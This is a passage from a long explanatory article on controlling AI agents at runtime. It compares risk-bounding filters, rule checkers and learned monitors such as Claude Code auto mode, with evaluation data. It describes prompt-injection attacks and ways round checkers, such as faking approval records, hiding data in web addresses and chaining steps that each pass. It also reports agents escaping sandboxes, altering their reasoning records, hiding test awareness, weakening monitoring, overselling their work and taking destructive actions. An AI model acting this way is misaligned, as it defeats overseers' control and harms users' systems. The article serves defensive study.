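R(k, s) = the maximum, over permitted actions, of the highest expected R(k − 1, s′) that the logs cannot rule out

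where s′ is the next state. R is 1 in a harmful state and 0 once the agent has stopped. Because the formula takes the worst permitted action at every step, the limit holds for any model behind the filter, even a hostile one. If R is too high at the start of the task, the software forbids actions one at a time until it is low enough.

The filter is cautious because it accounts for outcomes that the data cannot rule out. Suppose there are 100 combinations of state and action, each with two possible outcomes, and the engineer wants 95% confidence in all the estimates at once. If an action could cause harm but never did in 1,000 logged uses, the upper bound on its chance of causing harm is 6.4%. After 10,000 harmless uses, the bound falls to 2%. If the logs contain too few uses of an action, the calculation uses the worst outcome the action could have. The company can therefore learn which actions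 are dangerous before a disaster happens.

This caution made a large difference in a simulated file system. The logs came from 4,000 episodes in which a careful scripted agent never did harm. A filter that took the logs at face value calculated zero risk and forbade nothing, and a hostile agent then did harm in every test. Baheri and Wei's filter forbade 4.2% of state-action combinations, and the hostile agent did no harm.

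The researchers put the same filter in front of seven agents, six of them built on small Qwen2.5 language models. Each agent ran 150 episodes. In about a quarter of these, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the worst agent did harm in 84.7% of its episodes. With the filter, no agent did harm in any of the 1,050 total episodes, which by the rule of three puts their average rate below about 0.3%. Without the filter, the largest model obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The filter stopped all of these attacks, and the model still completed 55.3% of its tasks, as many as before.

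The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Stopping must always be possible and safe, which is reasonable for a file system but not for a moving car. The engineer must also know every possible outcome of an action, though not how likely each one is. Above all, the list of facts must include everything that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test detected a problem in four of the seven cases it could check. However, passing such a test doesn't prove that a list is complete. Even a complete list protects only against the harms that the engineer has defined, so if those don't include sending a confidential email, the filter may allow it.

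## The case for explicit rules on each action

Baheri and Wei's filter uses logs to determine which actions to forbid, but often a company already knows. The refund shop can decide without 10,000 logged payments that its agent must verify a customer's identity before paying. Supporters of explicit rules would have the shop write that requirement as a specification, a statement precise enough for a machine to check. A checker outside the model would then apply it to every proposed tool call.

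When a checker tests each action against explicit rules, the model's intentions matter much less. The checker rejects an unverified refund whether the model misread its instructions, fell for a customer's trick or set out to do harm. It also returns the same result whenever it receives the same call and the same history, so an auditor can replay a decision months later and see which rule produced it.

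### What a checker can enforce

Computer scientists divide the requirements on a running program into safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property rules out some bad event, such as a refund to an unverified customer. An agent that breaks it does so at a definite moment, and nothing the agent does later can undo the breach. A liveness property requires some good event to happen eventually, such as every customer getting an answer. No finite record can show a breach, because the answer might still come later. Every requirement on how a program runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

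Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out exactly what a monitor can enforce when all it can do is watch a program and stop it. He described such monitors as security automata, which read the program's actions one at a time, keep track of a state, and halt the program when the next action would break a rule. A security automaton can take the whole history into account, but it can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce a requirement that an agent answer every customer, for example. The agent may still reply however long a customer has waited, so the monitor never has grounds to halt it, and halting it would guarantee that no reply came.

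Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property. If every customer must get an answer within three days, any breach happens at a definite time. But a monitor that can only halt the agent still can't enforce the requirement, because the deadline can pass while the agent is halted. Basin et al. (2012) extended Schneider's theory to cover events that a monitor can observe but not prevent. A monitor that can insert actions as well as block them can also help by sending a holding reply on the third day.

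Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, builds the same distinction into the design of controllers. It describes a plant as producing a string of separate events. The supervisor can prevent the controllable events, but it can't prevent the uncontrollable ones or force any event to happen. In the shop, a refund call is controllable, but a chargeback, in which the customer's bank takes the money back from the shop, is not.

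Suppose the shop decides that no order may have both a refund and a chargeback. Once the agent has paid the refund, the supervisor can't stop the bank from issuing a chargeback, so it has to refuse the refund while a chargeback is still possible. The theory provides a method for computing the supervisor that meets the specification with the fewest restrictions. Here even that supervisor would refuse almost every refund, so the shop would do better to change the rule.

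### One rule in three forms

As a sentence, the shop's rule is "no refund before identity is verified". To write it as a formula, number the agent's tool calls 1, 2, 3 and so on:

for every t:  refund(t) ⇒ there is a t′ < t such that verified(t′)

Here refund(t) means that call t is a refund, and verified(t′) means that call t′ was an identity check that succeeded. The same rule also fits in a machine with two states, which starts in "unverified":

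| State | Identity check succeeds | Refund proposed | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Move to "verified" | Block | Allow, no change |
| Verified | No change | Allow | Allow, no change |

Now run the machine on two conversations.

| Call | First conversation | State afterwards | Second conversation | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the help pages | Unverified | Search the help pages | Unverified |
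| 2 | Check identity: succeeds | Verified | Check identity: fails | Unverified |
| 3 | Refund $40: allowed | Verified | Refund $40: blocked | Unverified |

A plain permission list can't express the rule because the third call is identical in both conversations. It only covers which tools an agent may use, so it would either allow both refunds or block both.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, make the point general. They treat each rule as a function

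π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

where A is the agent's identity, P is the path (everything it has done so far in the task), s* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a set of facts shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. For the refund rule, π is 1 if s* is a refund and P contains no successful identity check, and 0 otherwise. A permission list is the special case that uses only A and the type of action. An instruction in the model's prompt isn't a case at all, because it makes some paths less likely without evaluating any of them.

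A path may run to thousands of steps, but the checker rarely has to reread it. For most rules, software can keep a short summary of the path, such as whether a person has approved the task and how sensitive the data read so far has been. The two-state machine is a summary of this kind, with only one yes-or-no fact.

Some rules can be checked only with records from more than one agent. An investment bank may have one agent that advises on a secret merger and another that trades shares. If the advisory agent passes a task to the trading agent, confidential information can go with it, even though each agent has stayed within its own permissions. A checker needs both agents' records to detect this.

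Kaptein and colleagues combine the rules into a single score, the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten rules each give 0.1, v is 0.65, so the checker may block an action that no single rule would have stopped. The formula also holds only if the rules are independent, which related rules seldom are. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that large sets of rules can block too much, and that nobody yet has enough labelled records to turn the scores into true probabilities. Most of the rules they expect organisations to need are yes-or-no tests, which avoid the problem of probabilities. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and its lead author also works with Kyvvu, a company that develops a rule engine of this kind.

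### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforcement

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language for such rules. Each rule names a trigger (the event that activates it), one or more conditions to check, and an enforcement. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. The software can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or send the model a description of the violation and let it plan again.

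The researchers tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, handle household objects and drive cars. They compared each agent with and without the rules, but didn't compare the rules with other safeguards.

The coding agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and tried to run a program in response to 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is over 90%, which matches the share flagged after excluding two categories where the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Human inspectors let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless. The rules were weakest on side-channel flaws, where they flagged only 3 of 25 programs. These flaws leak secrets indirectly, for instance through how long a program takes.

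AgentSpec's rules stopped the household agent from carrying out any of the hazardous instructions. Without them, it carried out such instructions in nine of ten categories, including 79% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. One rule covered 96 dangerous scenarios by letting the agent pour liquid only on objects listed as safe to wet. The agent's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules. In the driving test, handwritten rules prevented the violation in all eight scenarios, while rules written by OpenAI's o1 model prevented it in five.

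Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, excluding the time a person spends confirming an action, while the agents' tasks took 10 to 25 seconds. The results are good evidence that rules can stop dangers their writers anticipated, with little computing time. They provide little evidence about new dangers, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same categories of risk that they tested.

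### Agent-C: checking a call as the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, which applies rules about the sequence of actions while the model is still producing a tool call. Before the agent can open a customer's order, it must have found the customer by email, the order must exist, and the order must belong to that customer. The two-state machine doesn't check ownership, so it would let a verified customer collect a refund on somebody else's order.

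When the model proposes a call, Agent-C looks up any facts it needs in the shop's database and adds the call to the record of the session. It then translates the record and the rules into one logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. If the solver finds a way to finish the session without breaking a rule, the call goes ahead. If the solver finds none or runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call, moves the model back to the point where the call began and has it generate another.

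Going back in this way requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies selling closed models usually withhold. For those models, Agent-C has to request a whole new reply. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 42.1% of retail tasks when Agent-C went back and 36.5% when it requested a new reply.

The tests used the simulated customers of τ-bench, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The researchers added 17 adversarial tasks in each setting, in which the customer wants something the rules forbid. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the written policy in plain English. These are the retail results:

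| Model and safeguard | Ordinary tasks with no rule broken | Ordinary tasks completed with no rule broken | Adversarial tasks with no rule broken | Adversarial tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% | 70.6% | 13.7% |
| with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 66.7% | 19.6% |
| with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 0% |
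| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% | 70.6% | 3.9% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, followed the rules in 93% of ordinary tasks but in less than 25% of adversarial ones. A shop that tested it only on honest customers would have badly overestimated how often it followed the rules.

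Agent-C also raised the share of tasks completed, because a blocked model gets another chance and often takes the step it had skipped, such as verifying the customer. Agent-C did not always outperform AgentSpec, since Qwen3-32B completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%). Agent-C slowed the agent down. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds to complete an ordinary task with Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without a safeguard, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard.

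### What "100% conformance" establishes

The perfect scores follow from Agent-C's design. There is a proof that if a session has followed the rules so far, it will still comply after any call that Agent-C allows. The experiments mainly confirm that the software works as the proof describes. The proof is better evidence than the scores, since a perfect score on 17 adversarial scenarios would alone be compatible with a harm rate of up to 16%.

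Conformance means only that the agent broke none of the coded rules. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B still failed to complete almost half of the ordinary retail tasks. The coded rules may also differ from the written policy. The refund rule, for example, checks for the name of a gift card but not whether the card exists.

A rule can also depend on a record that the agent controls. Some actions in the test require the customer's explicit approval, which the agent records by calling a tool named "action_confirmed". If the agent calls that tool without asking the customer, the record still contains an approval and the next step conforms to the rule. The shop could fix this by having the customer press a button that the agent can't operate.

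Schneider's limit applies here too. Agent-C accepts rules that require a later action, such as closing every file the agent opens. It lets the agent open a file because the agent could still close it later. If the model then tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C can end the session with an error, but it can't make the model close the file. The theorem about complete sessions covers only those that end without such an error.

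### Rule engines on the market

Cloud companies already supply checkers of this kind. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one on 3 March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The checker runs at a gateway outside the agent's code and checks each tool request against rules written in a language called Cedar. A company can write a rule in ordinary English and have software convert it to Cedar. According to AWS, the gateway blocks everything by default once a company attaches a set of rules, and each rule then grants a specific permission.

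Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so it can't use the agent's history to express the refund rule. In the summer of 2026 AWS added a second language, Dogwood, that can. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares arrived within the past hour. Other rules can limit how often an action happens or keep a running total below a cap.

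Running totals are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 limit that requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero at each check. A rule that differs by one word and adds up requested transfers blocks the third, because the total reaches $6,000.

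Rules that depend on past actions have other drawbacks. Cedar comes with tools that can prove facts about a whole set of rules, but these tools don't work on Dogwood's history conditions. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Dogwood doesn't yet support rules about what must eventually happen, though they are on its roadmap. AWS also limits each condition to the past 24 hours, so the shop couldn't use one to cap a customer's refunds over a month. The history covers a single session, and the calling software supplies the session's identifier. If that software starts a new session, every count returns to zero, so the shop shouldn't let the agent choose the identifier.

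Microsoft (2026) released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April, promising checks in under a millisecond. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* describes the toolkit's rule engine as stateless, meaning it keeps no history of its own. In May, Microsoft presented the toolkit as a companion to Agent Framework, its framework for building agents. Kyvvu's engine works with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and with LangChain, a popular open-source framework.

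It is harder to tell whether these products reduce harm. AWS's documentation explains how to measure the delay each history check adds, but it gives no figures on incidents before and after a company adopts the rules. A company could collect such figures fairly easily. AWS offers a mode that records the actions the rules would block but lets them through, so a company could run it for a month, count the real violations, and then turn enforcement on.

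### Training and the structural boundary

McCann (2026) argues in *The Two Boundaries* that training can't replace a checker, even for well-behaved models, because it makes bad actions less likely but not impossible. Small chances add up over many actions. If the refund agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the rules on each refund, it would have a more than 99% chance of doing so at least once in a year of 50,000 refunds.

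McCann also relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program's behaviour has a given property, such as never breaking the shop's rules. But a checker can easily decide whether one refund request comes with a verified identity, because it only has to read a few fields.

The theorem is a good reason to check requests instead of trying to predict programs, but it adds little to the case against training. It rules out a test that is right about every program, but still allows one that refuses whenever it is unsure, as Agent-C does. The simpler argument about small chances already shows that training alone can't guarantee compliance.

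McCann proposes separating computing from acting. The agent's code may calculate anything, but to affect the outside world it has to submit a structured request at a single boundary, which checks the request and then carries it out or rejects it. In McCann's own system, run by the company Mashin, the checks added no measurable delay. A companion paper contains 454 machine-checked theorems about the design. McCann accepts that a boundary will enforce even a bad rule, that training is still needed to shape what models say, and that most existing agent software would need rebuilding.

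Critics can reply that a boundary covers only the actions routed through it. In McCann's example of an ordinary system, an agent's outgoing emails pass through a filter, but the agent can hide confidential data in a web address and send it out through its browser. McCann's design would close that route by construction, but products added to existing agents often can't. AWS's gateway applies only to the tool traffic that passes through it, and its history rules don't control requests between a gateway and agent software in different accounts or regions.

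Agents that can run code are the hardest case. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such an agent could write its own function for sending email instead of calling the approved tool. It could also bundle many actions into one script, which the checker would treat as a single step. They recommend restricting code execution or confining it to a sandbox, so the rules' effectiveness depends on how well the agent is isolated.

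Even a complete boundary may fail against an agent that has learned the rules and chooses steps that each pass but together produce the forbidden result. Kaptein and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that current agents don't do this, but call the assumption fragile. OpenAI's testers later found deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes the assumption look more fragile. One proposed defence is to simulate where a sequence of steps is heading before allowing the next one. The simulation would probably need a model to guess what the agent will do, and the checker would then lose some of the predictability that made explicit rules attractive.

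## The case for learned monitors, and what their deployment shows

Supporters of learned monitors accept some loss of predictability because they can't write exact rules for many hazards. A shop can easily write a rule that requires an identity check before a refund, but a rule for "do only what the user asked for" is much harder to write. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. Deleting branches on the programmer's own computer is probably fine, but deleting branches shared with colleagues may destroy their work. A checker has to interpret the request to tell the difference, so supporters use a trained model.

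Developers also cannot list every bad shortcut in advance. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how its Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, and found workarounds for a web tool's limits. These cases did little damage. A rule that bans one workaround does not stop the next, but a monitoring model can judge an unlisted workaround by what it achieves.

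### How auto mode decides

The fullest public evidence on a deployed monitor of this kind concerns auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The agent originally needed its user's approval for every command and file change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. The alternatives were to confine the agent to a sandbox, which took effort to configure, or to switch off the requests, which left the user with no protection. In auto mode, a model called the classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

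Claude Code allows many actions without sending them to the classifier. These include actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and narrow kinds of action the user has approved in advance. They also include edits to files inside the project, because programmers can normally review and undo those. The classifier checks the rest, including web requests, changes outside the project and shell commands, which are typed instructions that run other programs.

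The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations, because they might lead the classifier to approve an action it should block. It also removes the results that tools return, since hostile instructions usually arrive that way, for example in a web page. When Anthropic put this material back, the classifier got worse at spotting actions that went too far. When Anthropic removed the user's messages too, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. A drawback of the chosen design is that if the agent deletes "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

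The agent still reads the web page, so a separate detector scans tool results and adds a warning when the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent.

The classifier works in two stages. It first reads the conversation and produces a single token, yes or no, for whether to block the action, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the action goes ahead. If it answers yes, it rereads the conversation, reasons in writing and makes the final decision. Its instructions include more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as disabling logs, and each organisation can add its own. So the classifier also applies written rules, but it has to interpret them.

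When an action is blocked, the session continues. The software returns the denial to the agent as the result of its tool call, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. The refund gate built by Uddin and colleagues gives the same kind of feedback with its "revise" verdict. After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and a person has to decide. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the process.

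Agents can also delegate work to other agents. The second agent receives its orders from the first, so everything it does looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions before that agent returns its results.

### Eight catches and forty false alarms

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted and somebody refused the action or flagged it later. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

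| | False positive rate, real actions | False negative rate, overeager actions | False negative rate, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only dangerous actions that somebody noticed.

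In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix that was worth its side effects.

How useful a block is as a warning depends on how common danger is. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. With a 17% false negative rate, the monitor catches about 8 and misses about 2. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. Only about one block in six therefore stops something dangerous. In general, the share of blocks that are correct is

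p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of actions that are dangerous, m is the false negative rate and f is the false positive rate. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the share falls to about one in 49. Using the first stage alone would catch about 9 of the 10 dangerous actions, but with roughly 850 false alarms.

Five false alarms for every real catch are less of a problem here than they would be for a human reviewer, who would wear out, because the agent usually needs only one retry after a false alarm. An agent doing only harmless work would take about 5,000 actions on average to collect twenty denials. The misses are more worrying. If an agent kept proposing dangerous actions, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of the first three succeeded. The real chance could be higher or lower, because an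 agent may change its approach after a denial and the classifier may repeat its mistakes.

Nobody has a single reliable figure for p. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used an AI judge to look for severe misbehaviour in two collections of coding sessions. In one, agents weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions and seriously oversold their work in 1.8%. In the other, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. Each session contains many actions, so the rates per action must be lower.

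### The August evidence

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August, and presented its evidence for the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The largest test compared the monitor with people. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

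| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring both to approve every command would have caught 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

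An advantage of the test is that people and the monitor judged identical commands, but the setting was artificial. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have approved requests more freely than an engineer in charge of a live database would. Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of requests, but this doesn't show how they treat dangerous ones, since most real requests are probably harmless. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so we can infer little from the 89% about ambiguous ones. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, and a monitor can catch more dangerous commands simply by blocking more commands overall.

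Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only those from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did, with 7 out of 10 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and on how clearly the user had asked for that harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

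These users were doing real work, but they chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced, or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects. The grading model could also have misjudged what users wanted, which is the classifier's most common mistake.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer simply because more of its harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, and the safety systems flagged all ten in both. If they flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions in total, the seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish how often it flags sessions in each mode.

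Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After seeing some of the successful attacks, Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. Across the seen and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

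Because the test included unseen attacks, this is good evidence that the improvement was general. But the 7% figure is a little low as an estimate for new attacks, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the classifier originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, its miss rate on them fell to about 8%. Neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

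Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether text that an agent reads can hijack it. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without approval checks, so most of the resistance comes from the models rather than the monitor. The protection a monitor can add is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with the automatic review in OpenAI's own coding agent.

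If an attack's success depends mostly on the scenario, finding no successful attacks in 72 scenarios is still consistent with a success rate of about 4%. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack hidden in an ordinary-looking software package.

All of this evidence comes from a company assessing its own product. Anthropic ran or commissioned the tests, chose what to publish, and reported in the same announcement that business users of auto mode finish about 25% more code changes. The use of outside testers helps, but Anthropic set the questions they worked on.

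There is some evidence that auto mode has prevented harm in real use. Inside Anthropic, it stopped an agent that was trying to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups of machine workloads and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic also says auto mode is "doing real work" at Gusto, a payroll company, citing the roughly 10% of sessions there that include a denial. That figure is weak evidence because, at the March false positive rate, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

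### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested harder cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits, such as a request to clean up files without saying which ones. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

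Part of the problem was that the classifier never checks edits to project files, which made up more than a third of the 253 actions and can sometimes do the same damage as a command. But it also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did check, and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they deliberately chose difficult requests. Their result shows how much a miss rate can depend on the mix of tasks, so a company whose staff give vague instructions shouldn't expect a rate of 17%.

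Another difficulty is that the text of a command may not reveal what it does. For example, "make clean" is commonly used to remove temporary files, but it follows instructions stored in the project, which could instead delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command.

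Under auto mode's design, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. However, the researchers used an open model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so Anthropic's own models might do better. Caper, the researchers' alternative, is a better comparison because they ran it inside Claude Code with the same two models. Caper first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. Software records what changed, which secrets the command read and whether it tried to connect to the internet. The approving model reads a short report of these effects, then either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

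With Caper, harm fell to 6.9%. The improvement came more from better information than from greater strictness. In the researchers' own agent software, the approving model wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it had only the conversation, and 1.0% when it also had the report. In one case with Caper, the model blocked a routine database update as possible data loss because the ​database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

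This is strong evidence that a learned monitor depends on its sensor, much as a feedback controller does. Caper has limits too. It can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as an email, and a malicious program might behave well during the trial run. Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against attackers who adapt to it.

### Chatbot classifiers and missing monitors

Developers also use classifiers to screen chatbot conversations. An input classifier checks what the user asks, an output classifier checks what the model writes, and either can stop a reply. They are especially useful for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, where a student's harmless question and a dangerous request may share most of their words.

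People keep looking for ways past these classifiers, so developers have to keep testing them. Anthropic pays outsiders who find weaknesses. It also aimed to build an internal method that would find at least as much as all of them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the rewards programmes it ran for its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Finding weaknesses faster helps developers fix them, but it doesn't show how many remain.

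A classifier can also be left off by mistake. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's classifier for biological risks never ran on a system that collected feedback from contractors. About 50,000 people had 133 million conversations on that system. A setting meant for internal testing had turned off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations, and staff read 62 that it had marked as high-risk. They found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help.

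The public knows of such lapses because Anthropic reports them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credits the company with voluntarily disclosing a lot of new information, some of it alarming, in its August report.

OpenAI had a more serious lapse in July 2026, when agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its monitor for written reasoning, which wasn't running, would have alerted the security team "more than a day before" the break-in. The claim is plausible but hypothetical, and OpenAI has an interest in believing that its existing tools were good enough.

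Anthropic's models also reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four known incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup gave them access, and they ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic believes those safeguards, including auto mode's classifiers, would have added a layer of defence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor the company has since built for its tests. When a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

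These lapses show that a miss rate measured on monitored actions can greatly understate the danger across a whole company, not that the classifiers judge badly. If a monitor covers only 80% of dangerous actions and misses 10% of those, 28% of all dangerous actions get through.

Some monitors read records only after the agent has acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that AI companies use these monitors to look for sabotage by their internal agents, and that people check whatever the monitors flag. OpenAI and Anthropic test these monitors by writing artificial records of harmful behaviour and counting how many the monitors find. The results apply to real sabotage only to the extent that it resembles the behaviour in the artificial records.

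### Monitoring what a model does not write

Auto mode judges actions, while OpenAI's missing monitor judged written reasoning. The two can complement each other, because a model may take a dangerous action without explaining it, or reveal a bad plan before doing anything wrong. But a model can alter or omit what it writes. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research read roughly 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning. Henry reports that the agents had researched how to falsify or delete their records, and that METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

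Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of how models work internally) at Anthropic, argues that this makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

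One way to do so is to translate activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

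The researchers used this method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An auditor who read only the model's replies would have missed these cases.

The translations can still be wrong. Training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward clear or true descriptions, so the two copies could pass information in ways that mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Such checks are practical in an audit that lasts several days, but harder for a monitor that must decide before an agent's next action.

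## The view that all three belong to one control structure

Systems-safety engineers hold that laws, audits, monitors and gates on tool calls all belong to one control structure, and that they differ mainly in what they can measure, what they can change and how quickly they act.

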